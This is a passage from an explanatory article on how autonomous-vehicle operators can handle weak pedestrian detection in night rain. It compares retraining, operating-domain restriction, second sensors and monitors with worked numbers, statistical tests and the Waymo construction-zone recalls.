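Under the proposal, a car could be driven remotely in night rain only if its automatic stop works in those conditions. Stopping is simpler than finishing the trip, but the car still has to avoid pedestrians as it stops. An emergency system that relies on the same camera model has the same weakness, so it needs a different sensor or a very low speed. Brettin and colleagues accept that their rule limits how far remote driving can extend the ODD, and they say there may be reason to break it in emergencies, such as rescuing people from a natural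 disaster. Their preprint develops the idea through a worked use case and doesn't test it on the road.

### When stopping is dangerous

An automatic stop seems the safest fallback because it needs neither a driver nor a connection, but the car stops in its own lane if it can't reach a suitable place. UN Regulation No. 157 requires the car to choose the stopping place that minimises risk in the circumstances, such as the hard shoulder, and to switch on its hazard lights. Systems may operate above 60 km/h only if they can change lanes during such a stop.

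Stopping in a lane to prevent a collision can cause one. If a car stops on a motorway in rain, a driver approaching from behind at 130 km/h might notice it from 150 metres. With 1.5 seconds to react and braking of 5 m/s² on the wet road, that driver needs about 185 metres to stop and would hit the car at about 67 km/h. Towns have the same problem at lower speeds. Several members of Brettin's team had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They found a high probability of a rear-end collision even when the car braked no harder than a human driver would.

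The Waymo car on San Francisco's flooded crosswalk got in other drivers' way, but a far worse case occurred in the same city on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked but hit her too. It then tried to pull over out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), causing serious injuries. Cruise said the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car started to pull over when it should have stayed where it was.

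The Cruise car followed a sensible general rule, since a car at the kerb is usually safer than one in a live lane. The rule failed because the car's information about the person was wrong, and a weakness in perceiving people could cause a fallback to fail in the same way.

Frequent false alarms can make automatic stops cause more injuries than they prevent. One of the monitors tested by Salvi and colleagues raised about 160 alarms for every hazardous miss it caught. Suppose a car stopped at each alarm, each stop had a 1 in 1,000 chance of injuring someone, and each hazardous miss had a 1 in 10 chance. For every miss prevented, the stops would cause an average of 0.16 injuries and avoid 0.1. A gentler first response, such as slowing down, would let the car keep using the monitor without the risk of stopping at every alarm.

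### Moving the risk to a person

The main objection to handover is that it passes a dangerous situation to whoever is least prepared for it. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, takes this position in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, arguing that responsibility should not pass to the user while an automated system is driving and that regulators should not underestimate the demands on people who supervise such systems.

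A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 supports the objection. An Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. US investigators found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber relied on the safety driver to step in, who was looking at her phone until about one second before the collision. An alert person would have had time to brake, but the system gave no useful warning, and long periods of uneventful driving make it hard for anyone to stay alert.

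The objection is weaker for systems that give notice and keep driving until the driver responds. UN Regulation No. 157 also requires the car to check that the driver is available. At least two signs, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, must each have confirmed this within the last 30 seconds. If they haven't, the car warns the driver and must issue a takeover request no more than 15 seconds later. A driver who falls asleep just after a successful check could therefore be asleep for about 55 seconds before the car begins to stop. At 130 km/h the car travels 2 km in that time, so the system has to drive just as well with the check as without it.

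Rules for other automated vehicles are moving the same way. The UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the software company AUTOCRYPT, describes a requirement that a system with a human fallback still bring itself to a lower-risk state if that person is absent or doesn't respond.

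Even a well-prepared driver takes over the rainy night along with the car. Let $R_s$ be the system's risk of injury per kilometre in the weak condition, $R_h$ the human driver's risk there, $c$ the risk that each handover adds and $d$ the distance left in the condition. Handing over reduces the total risk if

$$d\,(R_s - R_h) > c$$

Suppose that at night in rain the system causes 3 injuries per million km and the driver causes 1, and that every million handovers cause 10 injuries. Handing over is then worthwhile only if more than 5 km of rain lie ahead. Frequent short showers could make the car switch back and forth, adding the handover risk each time. The driver can avoid this by keeping control until the forecast is dry for the rest of the trip.

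## Comparing the options on one worked example

The case for each option depends on a few numbers, such as how common the condition is and how often a second sensor fails together with the camera. A worked example can show which of these numbers determine the choice. All the inputs below are invented, even those that resemble experimental results.

A fleet drives 100,000 hours, 2% of them at night in rain, and its cars meet a pedestrian once every two hours on average, whatever the conditions. That gives 1,000 encounters at night in rain and 49,000 in other conditions. The camera model loses the pedestrian for long enough to matter in 10% of the first group and 0.1% of the second, so it misses 100 pedestrians at night in rain and 49 in other conditions, or 149 in all. For now, all misses count as equally dangerous.

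### Misses left and hours lost

A monitor needs a fallback to act on its alarms, so the two share a row.

| Option | Illustrative input | Misses in the slice | Misses elsewhere | Total | Hours lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | None | 100 | 49 | 149 | 0 |
| Retraining | Miss rate falls to 3% in the slice and rises to 0.15% elsewhere | 30 | 74 | 104 | 0 |
| ODD restriction | Keeps cars out for 95% of slice hours | 5 | 49 | 54 | 1,900, plus any wrongly excluded |
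| Second sensor | Misses 20% of the people the camera missed in the slice | 20 | 49 | 69 | 0 |
| Monitor and fallback | Monitor catches 48% of slice errors, fallback works 90% of the time | 57 | 49 | 106 | About 780 |

Retraining prevents 70 misses in the slice but causes about 25 new ones elsewhere. If $s$ is the slice's share of encounters and $\Delta m$ the improvement in its miss rate, the gain disappears when the miss rate elsewhere rises by

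$$\Delta b = \frac{s}{1-s}\,\Delta m$$

With $s$ = 2% and an improvement of 7 percentage points, $\Delta b$ is 0.14 points. The whole gain would therefore disappear if the rate elsewhere rose from 0.1% to about 0.24%.

A cut from 10% to 3% is also optimistic. George and colleagues' best night-time result was a cut of about 30%. That would leave 70 misses in the slice and about 144 in all, barely better than no change.

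The damage elsewhere is also hard to detect before release. ISO (2019) expects a manufacturer to retest known triggering events on every release and check functions that a change could affect. But in a test with 10,000 encounters outside the slice, the old model would miss about 10 people and the new one about 15, and chance could easily produce that difference.

ODD restriction leaves the fewest misses but loses the most service, about 20 hours for each miss it prevents. Wrong exclusions can raise that figure sharply. If the weather check also cancelled 5% of the other 98,000 hours, the fleet would lose another 4,900 hours and prevent only two or three more misses, bringing the overall loss to 70 hours per miss prevented.

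The second sensor runs all the time, but its figure counts only its benefit in the slice. If it also caught 80% of the camera's misses elsewhere, its total would fall from 69 to 30, well below the total for restriction.

The monitor's 48% is the share of errors that the three runway monitors caught together. Guerin and colleagues warn that such results hold only for the model and operating domain in the test, so a monitor built for night rain could do much better or worse. The runway monitors rejected 39% of the images the model had handled correctly. Losing the same share of driving in the slice would take away 780 hours, or 18 for each miss prevented, hardly better than the restriction. If the monitor ran in all conditions, the fleet would lose 39,000 hours.

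### When the ranking changes

The next table changes one input at a time and gives the total number of misses.

| Change | No change to the system | Retraining | ODD restriction | Second sensor | Monitor and fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 149 | 104 | 54 | 69 | 106 |
| Slice is 0.5% of driving | 75 | 82 | 51 | 55 | 64 |
| Slice is 20% of driving | 1,040 | 360 | 90 | 240 | 608 |
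| Car recognises the slice in 30% of its hours | 149 | 104 | 119 | 69 | 136 |
| Second sensor misses 70% of the people the camera missed | 149 | 104 | 54 | 119 | 106 |
| Fallback works half the time | 149 | 104 | 74 | 69 | 125 |

With these inputs, retraining increases the total number of misses if the slice makes up less than about 0.7% of driving. Using the new model only in the slice would avoid the increase.

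In a rainy northern city where the slice makes up 20% of driving, retraining prevents 700 misses in the slice and causes only 20 elsewhere. The restriction still leaves the fewest misses, but it cancels 19,000 hours, almost a fifth of the service. An operator unwilling to cancel that much service would probably choose between retraining and a second sensor.

The restriction does worse than the second sensor if the car recognises the condition in less than 80% of slice hours, and worse than retraining if it does so in less than about 46%. The monitor in the example also depends on recognition, because it has to switch on in the slice and stay off elsewhere. For a slice such as children on residential streets, the car might almost never recognise the condition, and the restriction and the monitor would then each leave about 149 misses.

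If the second sensor missed only 2% of the people the camera missed, the total would be 51, slightly better than domain restriction. If it missed more than about 55% of them, it would do worse than retraining.

A weak fallback makes the restriction less effective, as well as the monitor. Suppose the operator uses forecasts to avoid half of the slice hours, and the other half begin when cars are already on the road. If the fallback gets 90% of those cars out in time, the restriction covers 95% of slice hours, as in the example. If it works only half the time, the restriction covers 75% and leaves 74 misses, more than the second sensor leaves.

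The monitor and retraining leave nearly the same number of misses, so a small change could alter which leaves fewer. The monitor does so only if its fallback works at least 95% of the time. Even a perfect fallback would leave 101 misses, because the monitor catches fewer than half of the slice errors. The multiplication also assumes that the fallback works equally well whatever triggered the alarm. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, points out that one sensing, model or timing failure can defeat both a safety check and the fallback behind it.

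Severity can also change the ranking. If slippery roads made a miss at night in rain twice as likely to injure someone, each of those misses should count double. The weighted totals would then be 249 with no change, 134 for retraining, 59 for the restriction, 89 for the second sensor and 163 for the monitor. Retraining would be clearly ahead of the monitor.

### The risk that an average can hide

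Besides a low total, ISO's 2019 edition requires that no scenario be systematically unacceptable for a specific vehicle. The options rank differently by the miss rate that remains when a car does drive at night in rain.

| Option | Miss rate in the slice | Compared with other driving |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 10% | 100 times as high |
| Retraining | 3% | 20 times as high |
| ODD restriction | 10% in the remaining 100 hours | 100 times as high |
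| Second sensor | 2% | 20 times as high |
| Monitor and fallback | 5.7% | 57 times as high |

The restriction leaves the fewest missed pedestrians in total, but it doesn't protect a pedestrian who meets a car it failed to keep off the road. Whether this matters depends on how the remaining 100 hours are distributed across the fleet. Suppose the fleet has 40 cars that each drive 2,500 hours, including 50 at night in rain. If the failures are spread evenly, each car still drives 2.5 hours in those conditions. But two cars may serve a valley that the weather radar doesn't cover, so the restriction never works for them. Each of the two would then miss about 3.7 people, compared with 1.2 for every other car, although the fleet's total would still be 54, which is within a fleet-wide limit of 60.

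Retraining can hide a weakness in the same way. If people in dark coats account for a fifth of encounters, a 3% miss rate could mean that the retrained model misses 13% of them and 0.5% of everyone else. So engineers also need to look for weak slices within the repaired slice.

The retrained model also moves risk from one group to another. The miss rate is 50% higher than before for people who walk in daylight or dry weather, in exchange for a lower rate for people out on rainy nights. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* tests the idea of net benefit with a more extreme hypothetical, in which automation halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. Philip Koopman and William Widen expect some of those affected to reject that outcome. They propose treating safety as a set of constraints, which can include limits on total harm, individual risks and patterns of harm.

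Their approach is stricter than the 2019 edition's principle of being at least as good overall, but somebody still has to decide how large an increase for daytime pedestrians is acceptable. Banning any increase would block many useful updates, since almost every new model makes some errors that the old one didn't.

### Published methods for choosing

The quickest published method is a rating table. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) borrows threat analysis and risk assessment from ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard for road vehicles. It rates each weakness by impact and by feasibility, which for weaknesses of this kind means how easily the failure can arise. For example, a data shift that leads to missed detections has a high impact but a medium feasibility, because such inputs are rare. The resulting risk is high, and the paper recommends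 uncertainty estimation and retraining. It rates slow output as a low risk, which developers may accept and monitor.

Such a table helps a team sort a long list of weaknesses, but it is too coarse for choosing between the options for one of them. Slices that make up 0.5% and 2% of driving could both count as rare, yet retraining makes the fleet worse in one case and better in the other. The ratings also leave out a treatment's effect on the model's performance elsewhere.

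Developers can also break an overall acceptance criterion into validation targets for separate scenario classes, as *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) describes. In the example, a limit of 75 misses might become 25 for night rain and 50 for all other driving. The restriction (5 and 49) and the second sensor (20 and 49) would meet both limits. Retraining (30 and 74) would fail both, and the monitor (57 and 49) would fail the one for night rain.

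Civil aviation also sets separate limits. Putze and colleagues explain that it sorts failure conditions into five severity categories, and that a catastrophic one must occur less than once in a billion hours. Reducing other failures can't offset exceeding that limit. *Risk Management Core* (2023) adds that developers may have to check a single risk against several acceptance criteria, so an option might have to meet separate limits for the slice, the fleet and each vehicle.

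Another published method is to multiply exposure, severity and controllability (how well the people involved can avoid the harm). De Gelder and colleagues apply it to classes of scenarios, estimating exposure from recordings of experienced human drivers on a set route. But exposure depends on the automated system, as Putze and colleagues point out. The worked example has the same flaw, because it assumes 0.5 encounters an hour under every option.

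Ferreira and Fallahi reject unsafe designs before comparing costs. In their case study, the reference design met every requirement for the vehicle as a whole but failed six checks for individual directions. The worst gap was in measuring the speed of objects ahead in city fog after a radar failure. The design passed only when they let the car stop, instead of driving on, after a camera, lidar or radar failure.

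That change made the hardware sufficient by reducing service. Ferreira and Fallahi counted how many such changes each design needed, but their cost model left out interrupted trips, towing and idle cars. Leaving these out of the worked example would make a restriction look free. Their order of steps is still the most useful of these methods, provided that the cost stage includes lost service.

### Can lost service be traded against risk?

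Compared with retraining, the restriction prevents about 50 more misses but loses 1,900 more hours of service, or 38 hours for each extra miss prevented. Compared with the second sensor, it prevents 15 more misses and loses 127 hours for each. If one miss in ten injured somebody, the restriction would lose about 380 hours per injury prevented compared with retraining, and about 1,270 compared with the second sensor. An operator who chooses retraining or the second sensor accepts more misses in return for more hours of service.

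Societies already make trade-offs of this kind. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), which proposes a maximum acceptable risk for each manoeuvre, notes that setting an urban speed limit implicitly involves weighing risk against traffic flow. For example, a 10 km/h limit on every street would save lives, but few towns want to slow traffic that much.

European rules differ on how openly a manufacturer may do the same. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin and colleagues, 2025) compares UN, EU, German and British law. Nolte and colleagues argue that overly cautious driving sacrifices mobility, so developers have to balance caution and mobility. UN Regulation No. 157 and the EU regulation for driverless vehicles require the absence of unreasonable risk compared with a competent and careful human driver. Neither explicitly mentions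 trading safety for mobility, although Nolte and colleagues think both could be read as allowing it.

The German rules contradict each other. One provision withdraws an operating permit if hazards to life and limb can't be ruled out. No vehicle could meet that standard if it were taken literally. Another provision accepts the level of risk typical of local traffic, and a third requires tests that can prove the vehicle is safer than human-driven ones. A manufacturer that kept its vehicles driving in night rain with a second sensor and 69 remaining misses might comply with one provision and break another.

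Nolte and colleagues found the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 the most open to trade-offs. The act requires an "acceptably safe standard", at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and also covers inconvenience to the public. The researchers drew no firm conclusion because the detailed rules to implement the act didn't exist when their review appeared.

Trading service hours against misses would give passengers the 1,900 hours and expose pedestrians to the extra misses. If hours could always offset misses, a popular enough service could justify almost any risk to pedestrians. It makes more sense to set the risk limits first and compare lost service only among the options that meet them.

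### A short decision procedure

The worked example assumes that each option could help at all, which depends on the cause of the weakness. Besides missing data, wrong labels, a weak model and the limits of the sensor, Czarnecki and Salay (2019), in *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, list three more sources of uncertainty in learned perception:

- an unclear definition of what the model should detect
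- scenes that are ambiguous in themselves, for example because something hides most of the person
- differences between development and operation, such as a misaligned camera

A different sensor or a domain restriction is more likely than retraining to help with ambiguous scenes. If annotators disagree on whether someone pushing a bicycle counts as a pedestrian, engineers have to settle the definition before they collect more images. If the camera is misaligned, a mechanic has to realign it.

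Engineers can then choose as follows:

1. Measure the slice's share of driving, its pedestrian encounters per hour, the rate of sustained misses and the likely severity. Measure the same for the rest of driving.
2. Find the cause. Drop retraining if the sensor never captured the person.
3. Check whether the car can recognise the condition in time and avoid it. If it can't, drop the restriction and any monitor that relies on recognising the condition.
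4. Set limits before comparing options: one for the fleet's total risk, one for the slice, and one for any single vehicle, place or group of people.
5. Calculate what each remaining option leaves, using cautious estimates. Include new misses elsewhere, people whom both sensors miss, and failures of the fallback. Reject every option that exceeds a limit, whatever it would save.
6. Choose among the others by lost service, cost and the time needed to install them. If none is left, combine options and repeat the calculation, or stop driving where the condition occurs.
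7. Work out the break-even values for the chosen option. If one lies within the margin of error of its input, measure that input better before committing to the option.

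## Restricting first and repairing later

A restriction takes effect quickly, so it can protect people while engineers retrain the model or fit a new sensor. The worked example leaves out this combination and compares the options as if an operator had to choose one and keep it.

Suppose the fleet in the example drives 100,000 hours a month and retraining takes six months. With no interim measure, the cars miss 149 pedestrians a month, or 894 before the new model arrives. With the restriction, they miss 54 a month, or 324 over the six months. The operator gives up 11,400 hours of service and prevents 570 misses.

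The sequence is then to restrict, repair, test and lift the restriction. Lifting it is the hardest step, as Waymo found in 2026.

### The construction-zone recall

On 11 April 2026 a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a planned freeway construction zone, and five more cars did so on 19 April. The company's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the events the next day. It restricted freeway driving until Waymo had introduced operational measures, including better awareness of freeway closures.

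On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes with active construction. Waymo told NHTSA that the software had wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards, had failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. Elliot Slade, a passenger on a May ride, said there were construction signs and flashing lights and that the car "sped up", according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. On 19 May the committee restricted freeway driving again, this time until Waymo had found and dealt with the root causes. On 8 June the company decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

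Waymo's filing of 17 June promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols" without much detail. The amended filing of 2 July describes a remedy that combines several of the options:

- The software recognises freeway construction zones better and gives them priority over other freeway hazards.
- The car slows down when it detects that it may be in such a zone, and responds better to emergency vehicles there.
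- Operational changes help Waymo to identify planned construction zones and keep cars out of them.
- Remote assistants can do more if a car enters one anyway.

Waymo began installing the software on 16 June, started to resume freeway operations on 25 June and finished updating the fleet on 29 June. According to the news report *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*, passenger freeway rides did not return until 29 July, when they resumed in Phoenix, with San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Miami to follow.

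The repair did not prevent eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, according to the documents of the next recall, cited in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo then changed its operating limits to reduce the cars' exposure to freeway closures. Three days later, three cars drove into coned-off lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred driverless Waymo cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, and the company withdrew them from freeways elsewhere. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles and keeps them off freeways as an interim measure.

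Waymo had restricted first, but its repairs seem to have fitted only the failures it had already seen. In April the cars missed closure signs on ramps in Phoenix, and in May they drove between cones in the Bay Area. The term "freeway construction zone" covers scenes that look quite different, so success with closed ramps is weak evidence that the cars can handle cones.

Crash records would not have helped with the decision either. At the time of the June recall, federal data listed only four incidents involving Waymo cars on or near Phoenix freeways, none of them in a construction zone. Six cars had entered such zones in April without causing a crash. An operator deciding whether to lift a restriction therefore has to count the dangerous behaviour itself.

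### How many clean encounters are enough

California will review its ban once Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. The department has not publicly set a numerical requirement, but the minimum amount of data needed to support any claim about a failure rate can be calculated statistically.

Suppose a car meets $n$ pedestrians at night in rain and detects them all. If the true miss rate were $p$ and the encounters were independent, the probability of such a clean record would be $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

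$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Showing a miss rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 encounters without a miss. If the car misses one person during the test, supporting the same claim takes about 473 encounters, and if it misses two, about 628.

A model that barely meets the limit will almost always fail this test. A model with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of getting through 300 encounters without a miss, and one with a rate of 0.1% has a 74% chance. The retrained model in the worked example, which still misses 3%, would pass about once in 9,000 attempts, so the operator would have to add a sensor or keep the restriction.

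Repeated attempts make a pass weaker evidence. A model with a true miss rate of 1% passes once in 20 tries. If engineers adjust it five times without improving it and test each version on 300 new encounters, the chance that at least one version passes is 23%. Reusing the same 300 encounters is worse, because the engineers then learn which pedestrians the model has to find. They should report every attempt and set a stricter limit for later ones.

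The encounters also have to be independent, and pedestrians in the same shower are not. If $m$ encounters share each night and $\rho$ is the correlation between misses on the same night, the effective number of encounters is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With 40 encounters a night and a correlation of only 0.05 between encounters on the same night, 300 encounters count as about 100 independent ones, and the bound rises from 1% to 3%. Spreading the 300 over 30 nights, ten per night, lowers the bound to about 1.5%.

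### Evidence from a condition the cars avoid

The better a restriction works, the more slowly the operator collects evidence about whether it is still needed. In the worked example, the test requires 300 encounters with pedestrians. Cars meet a pedestrian every two hours, so the test needs 600 hours of driving in night rain. An unrestricted fleet driving 100,000 hours a month in total would accumulate those hours in about nine days. Once the operator excludes night rain, cars drive in it for only 100 hours a month, when the restriction fails, and collecting the same evidence takes six months.

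The evidence has to come from elsewhere, and supervised driving is the closest substitute. Twenty test cars, each driving four hours per rainy night with a trained person at the wheel, would collect 600 hours in eight such nights. They would need 75 nights to show a miss rate below 0.1%, the rate outside the slice in the example. Waymo told CBS News that it would continue freeway testing with specialists behind the wheel during the ban.

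While a person drives, the model can run in the background, and engineers can compare its detections with where people actually stood. This measures the miss rate without letting the model endanger anyone. It can't fully test how the car responds, which matters when the fault lies partly in the software's priorities, as it did in the construction zones. Testing the response requires the automated system to drive, and each time the supervisor intervenes, engineers must work out what the car would have done next.

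Test tracks suit rare and dangerous cases. Engineers can spray water, dress a dummy in a dark coat and measure how far away the car detects it, without waiting for rain. They can also check that the car brakes in time on a wet surface. But 300 runs past one dummy on one stretch of asphalt are far from 300 independent encounters, so track tests are better at showing that a repair has failed than at estimating the miss rate on real streets.

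Simulation can vary a scene thousands of times, so it is useful for finding combinations of conditions that still cause trouble and for checking how the car responds to a late detection. Its weakness is that simulated sensor data, such as rain on the lens, may be easier for the model than real data. Engineers can check this by recreating scenes that the test cars drove and comparing the miss rates. If the miss rate is 4% in simulation but 9% on the road, the simulation results can't support a claim that the real rate is below 1%.

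An operator can use simulation to find the hard cases, track tests to confirm the worst of them, and supervised driving to measure the miss rate. Waymo officials said its cars went through software upgrades, simulation and testing during the summer break. Neither recall filing states how many closures the cars handled correctly before they returned, so outsiders can't tell how strong the evidence was.

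### Testing beyond the slice

Evidence from the slice is not enough, because the new software also drives everywhere else. The construction-zone remedy lowered the priority of other freeway hazards. A car that used to avoid an obstacle by moving into a coned-off lane may now have to brake in its own lane with traffic behind it. Tests in construction zones alone might never show whether it does that safely. A software release was also behind some of Waymo's school-bus violations, which is another reason to test widely.

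Engineers have plenty of recordings from outside the slice, and running the old and new models on the same ones makes small losses easier to detect. If two equally good models met different people, a gap like the worked example's 10 misses against 15 would arise by chance about one time in five. Suppose instead that both models met the same people, and the new one missed the same 10 as the old one plus 5 others. If the models were equally good, each of those 5 misses would be equally likely to come from either model, so all 5 would come from the new one only once in 32 times.

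The safeguards also need retesting after the model is retrained. An error monitor that compares detections with the old model's internal values no longer has a valid reference, so engineers have to rebuild it. If the operator lifts the restriction before they finish, the car will drive in the previously excluded condition with a monitor built for the old model.

### Widening the domain in stages

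An operator can limit the damage from a wrong decision by lifting the restriction gradually. In principle, Waymo expands this way, moving from closed-course trials to phased testing on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). California also requires separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. The California State Assembly counted 36 companies with permits to test with a driver and six with permits to test without one, and named Waymo as the only company with a deployment permit. A company can also move back a step, as Cruise did when it lost its permits for deployment and driverless testing.

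Waymo's permitted area in California grew in the same way. Until 21 November 2025 it covered the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose in the north and mainly the city of Los Angeles in the south (CBS News, *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*). The Department of Motor Vehicles then approved a much larger area. Waymo also needed the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) to approve its updated passenger safety plan, and the commission did so on 14 August 2026 (CPUC, *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, 2026). By November Waymo was carrying passengers in San Diego.

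Stages based on geography don't necessarily test the weakness. Waymo returned to freeways in Phoenix first, but the cone failures in May and the November incidents that led to the ban happened in the Bay Area. A first stage without incidents can also be misleading. Waymo's count starts on 1 October, and if it left out no earlier incident, its cars carried passengers on freeways for nine weeks without one. At the rate of the following five weeks, they would have had about 14. Freeway mileage may have been low at first because the return was gradual, or the roadworks or the software may have changed.

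For night rain, the stages should be based on what makes pedestrians hard to detect. The plan below is one possibility, and its limits are illustrative.

| Stage | Conditions | Cars | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | All night rain | 20, each with a driver | Miss rate below 1%, over at least 30 nights |
| Light rain | Up to 2 mm per hour, lit streets, 30 km/h | 5 driverless | No sustained miss in 300 encounters |
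| Moderate rain | Up to 5 mm per hour, lit streets, 50 km/h | 50 driverless | No sustained miss in 1,000 encounters |
| Full return | Up to the limit that tests support | Whole fleet | Continued counting of misses |

Keeping the number of cars small matters in the early stages because they all run the same software, so the same scene can confuse several of them. Seven Waymo cars entered closed lanes in a single day. After any sustained miss, the fleet should go back a stage until engineers have explained it. A driverless car that misses someone may not record the miss, so the cars in these stages also need a second sensor or a later review of their recordings.

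### Pressure to lift, and restrictions that never end

Restrictions cost money every day, so an operator has a reason to accept weak evidence that a repair works. Waymo paused freeway service while planning to expand to more than 20 cities by the end of the year, according to eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*. It resumed freeway operations without passengers nine days after the software rollout began, which looks fast, but waited nearly five more weeks before carrying passengers there. Nothing in the filings shows that revenue influenced the timing.

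The best protection is to write down the conditions for lifting a restriction when it begins, before anyone has invested in a particular repair. Someone who isn't responsible for revenue should then decide whether the evidence meets those conditions. In California, the regulator now has that role. Because it depends on data the company collects, it would need the number of encounters and every failed attempt as well as the final result.

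The opposite worry is that an interim measure becomes permanent because nobody returns to it. Once cars stop driving in a condition, they have no more incidents in it, and engineers turn to problems that still cause them. Waymo's flood restriction appeared to have no published final remedy after seven months. With a review date, the operator would have to either show progress or defend the exclusion openly.

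Sometimes a permanent exclusion is the right decision. Suppose night rain makes up 0.05% of driving in a dry city. A fleet that drives 100,000 hours a month would lose 50 hours to the restriction, so the 600 supervised hours needed for the 1% test would equal a year of lost service. The operator would also have to retrain the model, which could add misses in the other 99.95% of driving. In that case, the operator should write the exclusion into the specification as a lasting limit of the ODD and test how well the cars stay within it.
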